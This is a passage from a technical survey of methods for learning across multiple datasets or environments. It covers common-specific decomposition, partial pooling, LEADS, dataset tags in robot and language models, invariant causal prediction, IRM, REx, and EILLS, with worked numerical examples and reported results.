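They tested it on four image collections and five kinds of object. For cars, they scored each classifier by average precision, which measures how well it ranks images with a car above images without one. The pooled classifier averaged 0.699 over the four collections, the shared weights 0.709 and the combined weights 0.742, about the same as four separately trained classifiers (0.743). When they held out one collection for testing, the shared weights beat pooled training by 2.8% on average and in 24 of 25 comparisons. The 25 comparisons must include some averages, since five objects and four held-out collections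 make only 20 tests.

### Common-specific decomposition

Piratla and colleagues developed common-specific decomposition (CSD) to remove from the shared part what averaging leaves in. In their simplest data model, an example from dataset *i* with label y = ±1 is

$$x=y\,(e_c+\beta_i e_s)+\text{noise}.$$

Here e_c is a common feature, whose relation to the label is the same in every dataset, and e_s is a spurious feature orthogonal to it. Piratla and colleagues draw βᵢ, the strength of the spurious relation in dataset *i*, uniformly between −1 and 2. The relation therefore reverses in some datasets but is positive on average, so pooled training gives e_s a positive weight. The amount of noise also differs between datasets, so even the common feature gives some information about which dataset an example came from. A method that discarded every feature containing such information would also discard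 e_c.

A good classifier for dataset *i* has the form e_c + γᵢe_s, where γᵢ depends on βᵢ. More generally there may be k spurious directions. If the classifiers of all D datasets are the columns of a matrix W, CSD factorises it as

$$W=w_c\mathbf 1^\top+W_s\Gamma^\top.$$

The vector w_c is the shared classifier, and **1** is a column of D ones. The k columns of W_s are the directions in which datasets differ, and row *i* of Γ gives how far dataset *i* lies along each of them. The dataset-specific part is "low-rank" because k is small. Each dataset needs only k numbers of its own, whereas Khosla and colleagues fit a full set of weights for each dataset.

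This factorisation is not unique. Suppose two datasets have the classifiers (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), where the first number is the weight on the common feature and the second is the weight on the spurious one. Any vector (1, c) can be the shared part, with (0, 0.5 − c) and (0, 1.5 − c) as the specific parts. CSD therefore also requires the shared part w_c to be orthogonal (at right angles) to every column of W_s. In this example, only (1, 0) meets that requirement.

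Piratla and colleagues prove that the condition identifies the shared part in general. Suppose the true classifiers are e_c plus combinations of k spurious directions, W has rank k + 1, and the specific factors have rank k. Then w_c is the component of e_c orthogonal to all the spurious directions if and only if w_c is orthogonal to W_s. The main step of the proof is short. If w_c is orthogonal to W_s, its inner product with the classifier of every dataset is the same number, ‖w_c‖². Written in terms of the true directions, that inner product is

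$$w_c\cdot w_i=w_c\cdot e_c+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_{ij}\,(w_c\cdot e_{s_j}).$$

The rank condition means that no linear combination of the coefficients γᵢⱼ is constant across datasets, except the one whose weights are all zero. The sum can therefore be the same for every dataset only if each w_c · e_sⱼ is zero, so w_c has no component along any spurious direction. The condition requires at least k + 1 datasets. If the genuine direction partly overlaps with a spurious one, the shared part also loses that overlap.

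In a neural network, CSD splits only the final layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction. The training objective has three terms. The first is the prediction loss with the combined weights wᵢ = w_c + W_sγᵢ. The second is the prediction loss with w_c alone, so that the shared part learns to predict by itself. The third is a penalty that pushes w_c and the columns of W_s to be orthogonal and have length 1. After training, the final model uses only w_c, without W_s and Γ. Training takes about 1.1 times as long as pooled training.

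In a simulation with ten datasets of 100 examples each, pooled training gave weights in the ratio 1 to 0.2, while CSD gave weights in the ratio 1 to 0.03. Piratla and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the terms one at a time on a handwriting task, training on 76 writers and testing on 20 others.

| Terms in the objective | Accuracy on new writers |
|---|---|
| Shared loss only (pooled training) | 85.5% |
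| Combined loss only | 84.4% |
| Combined loss and orthogonality | 85.3% |
| Shared loss and orthogonality | 85.7% |
| Both losses | 85.8% |
| Both losses and orthogonality | 87.3% |

With only the combined loss, the split does worse than pooled training because part of the useful relation can end up in the dataset-specific weights and is lost when they are discarded. Using all three terms gives a modest gain of 1.8 points. The lemma also assumes fixed features and exactly known classifiers. In a deep network, the earlier layers could combine shadow and texture into one feature, and splitting the final layer could not separate them.

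### When a spurious relation enters the shared part

With two datasets, the orthogonality condition means taking the point nearest to the origin on the line through the two classifiers. In the table, the first weight is again the genuine one and the second is the spurious one.

| Dataset classifiers | Average | Shared part after removing the difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
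| (1, 0.8) and (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) |
| (1, 0.5) and (1.2, 1.5) | (1.1, 1) | (0.87, −0.17) |
| (1, 0.9) and (1.2, 1.1) | (1.1, 1) | (0.05, −0.05) |
| (1, 0.8) and (1.5, 0.8) | (1.25, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |

Averaging the classifiers (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5) gives (1, 1), which still has a spurious weight of 1. The two classifiers differ only in the direction (0, 1), and removing that component from either one leaves (1, 0), which has no spurious weight.

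If both classifiers are (1, 0.8), there is no difference between them to show that the second weight is spurious, so it stays in the shared part. The same can happen with the scanner texture at hospitals A and B, because with a common intercept, a texture weight of 1.792 fits both hospitals exactly.

Sampling error causes a different problem. Suppose the second dataset is small, and its estimated classifier is (1.2, 1.5) although the true one is (1, 1.5). The direction of difference is then slightly wrong, and the shared part becomes (0.87, −0.17), which is still far better than the average. But the damage depends on the size of the error relative to the real difference between the datasets. If the true classifiers are (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1), the same error of 0.2 makes the direction of difference (0.2, 0.2), and removing it eliminates nearly all of the genuine weight.

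The last row shows that the method assumes genuine relations are constant across datasets. If one hospital has sharper scans, the right weight for the shadow might be 1.5 there and 1 elsewhere. A spurious relation with the same weight in both places then looks more stable than the genuine one, so CSD keeps the spurious weight and discards the genuine one. The identifiability result is about which relations are constant, but whether those are worth keeping depends on the data.

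A spurious relation enters the shared parameters if it is the same in all the training datasets, or if the method averages it instead of projecting it out. It also enters if the dataset-specific part is too small to represent it, too heavily penalised or too poorly estimated.

The rank k is the size of the dataset-specific part. At k = 0, CSD averages the dataset classifiers, which reduces sampling error but keeps any spurious relation with a non-zero mean. At the maximum, k = D − 1, it removes every direction in which the estimated classifiers differ, even if they differ only because of sampling error. For values in between, it removes the k directions in which they differ most and averages over the rest. Piratla and colleagues measured the effect of k on recognising spoken words from new speakers.

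| Rank k | 50 training speakers | 100 speakers | 200 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled training) | 72.6% | 80.0% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 74.1% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 80.6% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 73.0% | 80.1% | 87.5% |
| 24 | 72.3% | 80.5% | 87.4% |

With 50 speakers, one direction works best and 24 directions are slightly worse than none. With 200 speakers, the choice of k hardly matters above 1. This fits the analysis, because more datasets make it easier to estimate the directions in which they differ.

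### Partial pooling and small datasets

Statisticians make a similar split in mixed-effects models, which assume that each dataset has its own effect and that these effects vary around a common mean. Suppose dataset *j* has a true effect θⱼ from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². Its nⱼ observations have variance σ² around θⱼ and an average of ȳⱼ. If μ is known, the best estimate of θⱼ is

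$$\hat\theta_j=w_j\,\bar y_j+(1-w_j)\,\mu,\qquad w_j=\frac{n_j}{n_j+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

This is partial pooling, or shrinkage. The estimate for a large dataset stays close to that dataset's own average, while the estimate for a small one moves towards the common mean. Shrinkage is stronger when the datasets truly vary less (small τ²). One of the methods that Daumé compares with feature copying has the same effect, because it penalises the squared distance between the new weights and those learned from another dataset. For a simple average, the strength of the penalty takes the place of σ²/τ².

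Suppose σ²/τ² = 100. One dataset has 1,000 observations and an average effect of 1, and another has 10 observations and an average effect of 0.2. Their weights wⱼ are 0.91 and 0.09. The estimate of μ averages the two effects in proportion to these weights, so it depends mostly on the large dataset and equals 0.93. The estimate for the small dataset is then 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.91 × 0.93 = 0.86.

So the small dataset has its own parameters, but they are nearly the same as the majority's. If its average of 0.2 is mostly sampling error, this is an improvement. But if the effect is the relation between texture and disease, and that relation really is weak at the small hospital, its patients get predictions based on a spurious relation from elsewhere. The formula minimises the average squared error over many datasets drawn from the same distribution, so the error on an unusual dataset can still be large.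 Two datasets also provide very little information for estimating τ².

### What to use on a new dataset

The model has no dataset-specific parameters for a new hospital. If the hospital has no labelled scans, the model has to use the shared parameters alone, as Khosla et al. and Piratla et al. intend. If it has some labelled scans, one can keep the shared parameters and fit new dataset-specific ones.

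The best shared part differs between the two cases. Suppose the classifiers are again (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), and the spurious relation reverses at the new hospital, so that a typical ill patient has the features (1, −1). The average classifier (1, 1) gives this patient a score of 0, which is no better than chance, while (1, 0) gives a score of 1. If the new hospital instead resembles the old ones, with an ideal classifier of (1, 1.2) and a few labelled scans, the specific part only has to learn a correction of 0.2 when it starts from the average, compared with 1.2 when it starts from (1, 0).

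Yin, Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *LEADS*, choose the average for this reason, in models of systems that change over time. In environment *e*, the rate of change of the state x is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)+g_e(x),$$

where f is shared and gₑ is specific. Since f = 0 with a separate gₑ for each environment would fit perfectly, they look for the split with the smallest specific terms, minimising Σₑ Ω(gₑ) subject to fitting the data. Ω measures the size or complexity of gₑ. If Ω is strictly convex, exactly one such split exists. For linear systems, the shared part of this split is the plain average over the environments. The split is unique, but unlike CSD's it keeps whatever the environments have in common on average, spurious or not.

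Yin and colleagues argue that methods that look for one predictor for all environments, such as IRM, do not suit these problems, because the correct equation really is different in each environment. They also derive how many examples n each of m environments must supply to keep the average test error within ε of the training error with probability 1 − δ. Leaving aside a minimum that applies in any case, it is enough that

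$$n\ \ge\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\frac1m\Big(\log\frac4\delta+\log C_f\Big)+\log C_g\right],$$

where C_f and C_g measure how many different functions each part can represent. All environments share the cost of learning f, while each must bear the full cost of its own gₑ. This is the case for keeping the specific part simple, although the authors note that such bounds are too loose to be informative for neural networks.

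They tested the method on simulated populations of predators and prey, with ten environments and a single 20-step series from each. The mean squared error was 0.508 for one pooled model, 0.0080 for separate models, 0.0031 for the split without a penalty on gₑ, and 0.0012 with the penalty. On two new environments, f alone could not predict the populations. When they kept f and fitted a new gₑ, the error soon fell below the lowest error of a model trained from scratch.

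All of these data were simulated and free of noise. *Learning Interpretable Hierarchical Dynamical Systems Models from Time Series Data* (2024) reports that LEADS struggled to capture the long-term behaviour of two standard chaotic systems, even after tuning. It also describes a method that gives each environment the parameters θ + Wξₑ, where θ and W are shared and ξₑ is a short vector. This has the same form as the classifiers in CSD. Adapting to a new dataset requires fitting only the few numbers in ξₑ, but this works only if the new dataset differs from the old ones in the same ways that they differ from each other.

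### Relations that only some datasets share

A relation can hold in several datasets but not all of them. For example, suppose two of four hospitals inject a contrast dye that makes diseased tissue show up with a bright ring. The ring is useful at those two hospitals and absent at the others. A model that uses only relations that hold at all four can't use it. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, notes that the set of useful features may shrink as the number of datasets grows, so a model built to work everywhere may be less accurate than one built for a limited range.

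Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. If the learned features must have exactly the same distribution in every dataset for each label, adding a dataset cannot increase how much information the best such features contain about the label. But some of the lost information may come from spurious correlations, so the theorem doesn't show that accuracy on new data must fall.

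Their model has six sub-networks, called experts, and a router that uses the image to set how much each expert contributes. Training pushes an expert to produce similar features for the same class in two datasets, more strongly the more the router uses that expert for both. No one has to specify in advance which datasets belong together, and the router doesn't need a dataset label at test time.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much invariance is useful by varying the weight of this alignment term on PACS, a benchmark in which a model trains on three styles of picture, such as photos and cartoons, and classifies objects in a fourth. They also trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the learned features.

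| Weight on invariance | Accuracy at identifying the source | Accuracy on the new style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At the highest weight, predicting the source or the object class from the features is barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time for the three sources and 14% for the seven classes. The best setting removes very little source information. The sweep used a single split of one benchmark, so it doesn't locate the best setting precisely, but the collapse at the highest weight is far too large to be chance.

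It is less clear that selective alignment explains the method's good results. Nguyen and colleagues used the same architecture on PACS and obtained 89.1% with no alignment, 87.1% when they aligned all datasets and 90.9% with the full method. Selective alignment without the terms that make routing confident and balanced gave 89.0%. So selective alignment alone avoided the harm of aligning all datasets but did not improve on no alignment. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the groups the router finds are not identifiable in general and may not correspond to any meaningful division of the datasets.

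### Dataset tags and dataset-specific layers

Large models for robots and language now often have a simple dataset-specific part. In robotics, this is because a command that moves one robot's arm may be meaningless for another. *X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each data source its own set of learned vectors, which the model receives along with the camera images and instruction, and shares the other parameters. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) puts a text description of the robot and its control system before each example and rescales the movements separately for each dataset. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) uses a baseline with a separate input layer for the actions of each type of robot, and describes this as common practice. *LAP* (2026) instead changes how the model represents actions, and reports transfer to new robots without any dataset-specific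 part.

These designs separate what differs between robots, but they have no counterpart to CSD's orthogonality condition, so nothing ensures that the shared parameters are free of spurious relations. A tag might even make a shortcut easier to learn, because it narrows down the task when few tasks occur in more than one dataset. Xing and colleagues also found that some datasets in the Open X-Embodiment robot collection split into several visually distinct clusters. One tag per dataset can't account for the differences between them.

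When training language models, the tag is usually the document's web address, placed before its text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched one trained on 100 billion without tags, while tags for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. However, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that short topic descriptions such as "technology leader biography" worked about as well as web addresses. The tags' level of detail may explain the disagreement, since *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed tags helped more than coarse ones.

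A model trained with tags may later have to work without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages. Five binary choices of grammar rule gave 32 possible grammars, and the tags revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. Even the models trained with tags saw half of their sentences without them. At test time, every model had to complete a sentence from its beginning, without tags. The table gives the share of completed sentences that were grammatical.

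| Choices revealed by tags in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With five-token prompts, the models trained with three or five tags almost always failed. Higuchi and colleagues could recover the grammar from the internal representations of the model trained without tags, but did no better than chance with these models. Tags had apparently reduced the need to learn to infer the source from the text. With longer prompts, the gap largely closed, and the models trained with one or three tags did slightly better than the untagged one. Average prediction loss improved only when the tags were also present at test time.

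## Keeping only the relations that hold in every dataset

Invariant learning discards the differences between datasets that split models keep in separate parameters, and the reason is causal. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from a patient's salt intake and the dose of a blood-pressure drug that the doctor prescribes at the same visit. Salt raises blood pressure through the same physiology at every hospital, but the dose depends on each hospital's prescribing policy. A model that uses only salt intake should therefore still work at a hospital with a new policy, even if the dose was the better predictor in the training data. More generally, supporters of invariant learning assume that the process producing the label stays the same while the rest of the distribution may change, so a predictor built on that process alone carries over to new environments.

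### Testing sets of variables

Peters and colleagues turned this argument into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). They assume the linear model from the analysis of pooled regression, in which the outcome depends on an unknown set S* of variables with the same coefficients β* in every environment. They also require the noise to be independent of the variables in S* and to have the same distribution in every environment. In a linear causal model without hidden common causes, the outcome's direct causes meet these conditions unless somebody intervenes on the outcome. The faster of ICP's two versions works as follows.

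1. For every subset of the variables, fit one regression to the pooled data using only that subset.
2. Test whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every environment, and reject the subset if they don't.
3. Report the variables that belong to every accepted subset.

Peters and colleagues illustrate this with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes, so ICP rejects the empty set. After accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so ICP accepts the set containing only YPL273W. ICP returns YPL273W if every other accepted set also contains it, and otherwise returns nothing.

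With tests at the 5% level, ICP has at least a 95% chance of reporting no variable outside S*. The test accepts S* itself at least 95% of the time, and when it does, every variable ICP reports is in S*, because ICP reports only the variables common to all accepted sets. Errors about other subsets can't then add a variable from outside S*, so ICP needs no correction for multiple tests, even though 20 variables give more than a million subsets.

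However, ICP often identifies few causes or none. With only one environment, the empty set always satisfies the invariance condition, so ICP identifies no causes. The same happens with several environments if the outcome has the same distribution in all of them. Merging two small environments gives the tests more data but removes a contrast, which Peters and colleagues describe as a trade-off between statistical power and identifiability. Researchers can also split one dataset into artificial environments, but only by a variable that the outcome doesn't affect. If the outcome is blood pressure, they can split patients by age but not by drug dose, because blood pressure can affect the dose.

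### When an invariant set beats pooling

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea for prediction instead of causal discovery. Its method also searches for subsets of variables that pass an invariance test, but then chooses the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. If all the datasets are identical, ICP reports no variables, while this method uses all of them, as pooled training would.

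Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that regression on an invariant set of predictors minimises the worst-case loss over all new datasets in which the outcome has the same distribution given that set. This assumption is about new datasets, so it cannot be tested on the training data. They believe no nontrivial guarantee is possible without an assumption of this type.

A hospital that expects ordinary conditions may care more about average performance than about the worst case. For this comparison, they use a model in which X is a cause of the outcome and Z is an effect:

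$$Y=X+\varepsilon,\qquad Z=cY+\eta.$$

Here c differs between datasets, as a prescribing policy might. Suppose X and both noise terms have variance 1, and the two training datasets have c = 0.5 and c = 1.5. Pooled regression then predicts 0.6X + 0.4Z, while the invariant model predicts X. Which model has the lower mean squared error on a new dataset depends on that dataset's value of c.

| c in the new dataset | Pooled model | Invariant model |
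|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.32 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.76 | 1 |

If c averages 1 over new datasets and has variance v, the pooled model's average error is 0.52 + 0.32v, so pooling is better than dropping Z when v is below 1.5. If c averages zero, the error is 1.32 + 0.32v and pooling is always worse. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove for Gaussian data that pooling never has the lower average error when c averages zero, and that for any other mean, dropping Z is better once c varies enough.

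Dropping Z is also wasteful if the new dataset has some labelled examples, because we can use them to estimate c for that dataset. In that case, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues keep the relation between X and Y from the old datasets but treat Z as missing from them, so only the new dataset determines how Z is used. This is close to fitting dataset-specific parameters for Z, and they offer no guarantee for it.

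### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching over subsets works only if the variables are meaningful by themselves, and the pixels of an image are not. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning the invariant features. Let Φ turn an input into features, let w turn the features into a prediction, and let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment *e*. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the constrained problem

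$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The constraint means that no environment would have a lower loss with a different classifier on the same features. For squared error and the usual classification losses, the best classifier depends only on the conditional mean of the label. The constraint is then equivalent to

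$$\mathbb E\big[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h\big]=\mathbb E\big[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h\big]$$

for every feature value h that occurs in both environments. The noise around this mean may differ between environments, which ICP doesn't allow.

The condition does not restrict feature values that occur in only one environment. The scanner texture therefore counts as invariant over hospitals A and B, where IRM gives the same model as pooled training.

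Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where IRM does remove a spurious variable. Their example has the same form as the model with X and Z, with c = 1 in both environments. X and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and η has variance 1. The table gives the regression coefficients for each choice of variables, with the mean squared error in brackets.

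| Variables used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | none (20) | none (40) |
| X | 1 (10) | 1 (20) |
| Z | 0.95 (0.95) | 0.98 (0.98) |
| X and Z | 0.09 and 0.91 (0.91) | 0.05 and 0.95 (0.95) |

X alone has the same coefficient in both environments, and the empty set trivially meets this condition too. IRM selects X because it has the lower loss of the two. This raises the training error more than tenfold compared with using Z, so the method is worthwhile only if the relation between Y and Z may change.

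### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The IRM constraint contains an optimisation problem for each environment, which makes it hard to use with a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, by restricting w to linear classifiers and replacing the constraint with a penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which changes smoothly and is zero when w is optimal. If they instead penalised the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, the penalty would be huge just before the model reached the right answer. For example, if the features are X and 0.01Z and σ² = 10, the best weight on 0.01Z is about 91, and it grows without limit as the multiple of Z shrinks to zero.

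This leaves a loophole. Shrinking the features and enlarging w to match doesn't change the predictions, but it drives the penalty towards zero. Fixing w at the number 1 closes the loophole, and Arjovsky and colleagues prove that among linear predictors this excludes no invariant one. Φ is then itself the prediction, and training minimises

$$\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

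The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the loss ½(Φ(X) − Y)², the derivative is E[(Φ(X) − Y)Φ(X)]. It is zero if multiplying all predictions in the environment by the same number would not reduce the loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random and coloured each digit red or green. The colour disagreed with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A model trained on the pooled data was 87.4% accurate in the training environments but 17.1% accurate in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.5% and 73.0% of a model that saw only grey images. But Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 partly by its accuracy in the test environment, and Kamath and colleagues note that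 nobody knows a principled way to choose λ without that information.

### Equal losses as the criterion

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a different criterion, REx, under which the loss itself should be equal across environments. In Colored MNIST, judging by the digit meets this criterion because it is wrong for 25% of images in both training environments, while judging by colour is wrong for 20% in one and 10% in the other. The simpler version of REx minimises the total loss plus λ times the variance of the environments' losses, so training may raise the loss in an easy environment to match a harder one. Unlike IRM, REx also responds to changes in the mix of inputs, and it did better than IRM on three variants of Colored MNIST that added such changes. But REx penalises differences in loss even when they come from noisier labels in one environment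 rather than from a poor model. In the example with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the invariant model has losses of 10 and 20, while pooled regression has losses of 0.92 and 0.96, so the REx penalty favours the pooled model. The paper reports poor results for REx when the noise in Y differed between environments.

### The two-bit example

Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether the loss and the penalty in IRMv1 together rule out every predictor that is not invariant. Kamath and colleagues found some that they do not rule out, using a reduced version of Colored MNIST with two bits of input. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit X₁, which stands for the digit, is a copy of Y whose sign is flipped with probability p. The bit X₂, which stands for the colour, is made the same way but with probability q. An environment is a pair (p, q), where only q varies between environments. The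 loss is half the squared error, so always predicting 0 has a loss of 0.5.

With training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), IRM predicts from X₁ alone, as intended. The mean of Y given X₁ = 1 is 0.5 in both environments, but the mean given X₂ = 1 is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. IRM therefore can't use X₂, and it predicts 0.5 when X₁ = 1 and −0.5 when X₁ = −1. The pooled model's predictions have the same sign as X₂. If the relation between X₂ and Y reverses, as in the environment (0.25, 0.9), the pooled model gets the sign of Y wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985, while IRM's loss stays at its training value of 0.375. The linear form of IRM, which requires only that the derivative in IRMv1 be exactly zero, gives the same predictor here.

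With training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), the linear form and exact IRM give different predictors. The table shows the losses and the predictions for X₁ = 1. If both bits change sign, so does the prediction.

| | Prediction if X₂ = 1 | Prediction if X₂ = −1 | Loss in (0.1, 0.2) | Loss in (0.1, 0.25) | Loss in (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
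| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form relies more on X₂ than the pooled predictor does, so its loss is higher when the correlation between X₂ and the label reverses. All three predictors take their sign from X₁ and classify equally well, so the higher loss comes from misplaced confidence.

### Why the relaxation admits the wrong predictor

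The derivative condition tests only whether multiplying all predictions by one common factor would lower the loss. A predictor can be too confident on some inputs and not confident enough on others, and the two errors can cancel. They cancel for the linear form's predictor in both training environments.

| Input | Prediction | True mean in (0.1, 0.2) | True mean in (0.1, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
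| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

Exact IRM rejects this predictor because the true means differ between environments, but the linear form accepts it because slight overconfidence on the common inputs offsets larger underconfidence on the rarer ones.

A little algebra gives all such solutions. Let a be the prediction when both bits are 1, and b the prediction when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1. With p = 0.1, the derivative is zero if

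$$a^2(0.9-0.8q)+b^2(0.1+0.8q)=a(0.9-q)+b(q-0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in q, so if they are equal for two values of q, they are equal for all values. Adding more environments of this kind therefore can't exclude any solution. Matching the terms in q gives 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the solutions are the zero predictor and the invariant predictor, which has a = b = 0.8. If a + b = 1.25, they are (0.956, 0.294) and its reverse, (0.294, 0.956). Training returns the solution with the lowest loss, here (0.956, 0.294).

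With p = 0.25, the second equation becomes a + b = 2 and has no real solution, which is why the linear form agreed with IRM in that case. For p below one half, the extra solutions exist only if p is less than about 0.146, which means the problem arises when the invariant bit predicts the label very reliably.

Adding environments helps only if it changes which solution has the lowest training loss. According to Kamath and colleagues, this requires an average q between 0.29 and 0.71. Increasing λ makes the result worse because it moves IRMv1's solution away from the pooled solution and towards the linear form's solution.

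They also trained neural networks on images coloured in the same way. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 clearly beat pooled training. With the flip rates from the second example, the two methods had about the same test loss, although the exact solutions had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse. The predicted disadvantage was clearer when the network processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

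Even exact IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct environments in which 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are both invariant. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second, which does worse than the first wherever θ is positive.

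### Invariant least squares

In linear regression, a stricter condition prevents errors from cancelling between variables. For a linear predictor β, the derivative condition in environment *e* is

$$\sum_j \beta_j\,\mathbb E\big[(y^{(e)}-\beta^\top x^{(e)})\,x_j^{(e)}\big]=0.$$

Fan and colleagues instead want the expectation to be zero separately for every variable that the model uses. Their method, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), minimises

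$$\sum_e\mathbb E\big[(y^{(e)}-\beta^\top x^{(e)})^2\big]+\gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq0}\ \sum_e\Big(\mathbb E\big[(y^{(e)}-\beta^\top x^{(e)})\,x_j^{(e)}\big]\Big)^2.$$

The penalty applies only to the variables the model uses, because the correct model's errors may still correlate with a spurious variable it leaves out.

In the example with X and Z, the model that uses only X has a total squared error of 30 and no penalty. Pooled regression fits about 0.06X + 0.94Z, which has a total squared error of 1.9 and a penalty of 0.2γ. EILLS selects X alone once γ exceeds about 158. The penalty is discontinuous, since adding 0.001Z to the invariant model raises it from 0 to about 500γ. Each variable must therefore be either included or excluded, and finding the exact solution requires searching all subsets.

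Call a variable pooled linear spurious if its correlation with the noise does not cancel across the environments. Fan and colleagues prove that β* is the unique solution for large enough γ if, for every set S containing such a variable, the best coefficients using only S differ between at least two environments. They also show that no weaker condition suffices for a method that uses only linear information. Two environments can be enough. The example satisfies the condition because the coefficients change for both sets that contain Z. It would fail if σ² were 10 in both environments, because Z would then look as stable as X.

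These guarantees are stronger than those for IRM. They cover finite samples, and the estimation error falls at the optimal rate for linear regression. With enough data, EILLS is very likely to drop every linearly spurious variable and keep every variable in S*. Fan and colleagues show that β* minimises the worst-case error over all distributions that share the invariant relation and have bounded variance. But the theory requires this relation to be linear, and the penalty detects only linear correlations with the errors.

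### Later versions

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replace the choice of a single set with a probability for every set. They compare two conditional distributions of the outcome given the variables in a set z, the local distribution pₑ in one environment and the distribution g in the pooled data. The posterior probability of the set is proportional to its prior probability times one ratio for each example (x, y):

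$$P(z\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ P(z)\prod_{(x,y)}\frac{g(y\mid x_z)}{p_e(y\mid x_z)}.$$

Here *e* is the environment that supplied the example, and x_z contains the variables in z.

If z is invariant, the two distributions agree and every ratio is 1. Otherwise the product tends to shrink as data accumulate. In the two-bit environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), for example, the product for X₂ alone is typically about 0.14 with 100 examples from each environment and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with 1,000 from each. Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the true set, and does so faster when the environments differ more.

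The proof assumes that only one set is invariant. In the two-bit example, X₁ alone is invariant, but so is the empty set, because half the labels are 1 in every environment. The data can't distinguish the two sets, so their relative probabilities depend on the prior. ICP would select no variables here, because the two sets have none in common.

Exact calculation again requires going through all subsets, so Wu and colleagues also developed an approximation that optimises one inclusion probability per variable. On gene data with 6,169 variables, it predicted more accurately than methods that had to screen the variables first.

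Jia and Bradic extend EILLS to datasets in which many outcomes are missing, for example because they are expensive to measure. A separate prediction model fills in the missing outcomes in each environment. If these values were treated as real, their errors could make a stable relation look unstable, or an unstable one look stable. Jia and Bradic therefore use the examples with known outcomes to correct the objective for these errors. Their guarantees depend on the share of missing outcomes and the bias of the predictions. On bicycle rental data, the method reduced prediction error even with a biased prediction model, if the bias was not too large.

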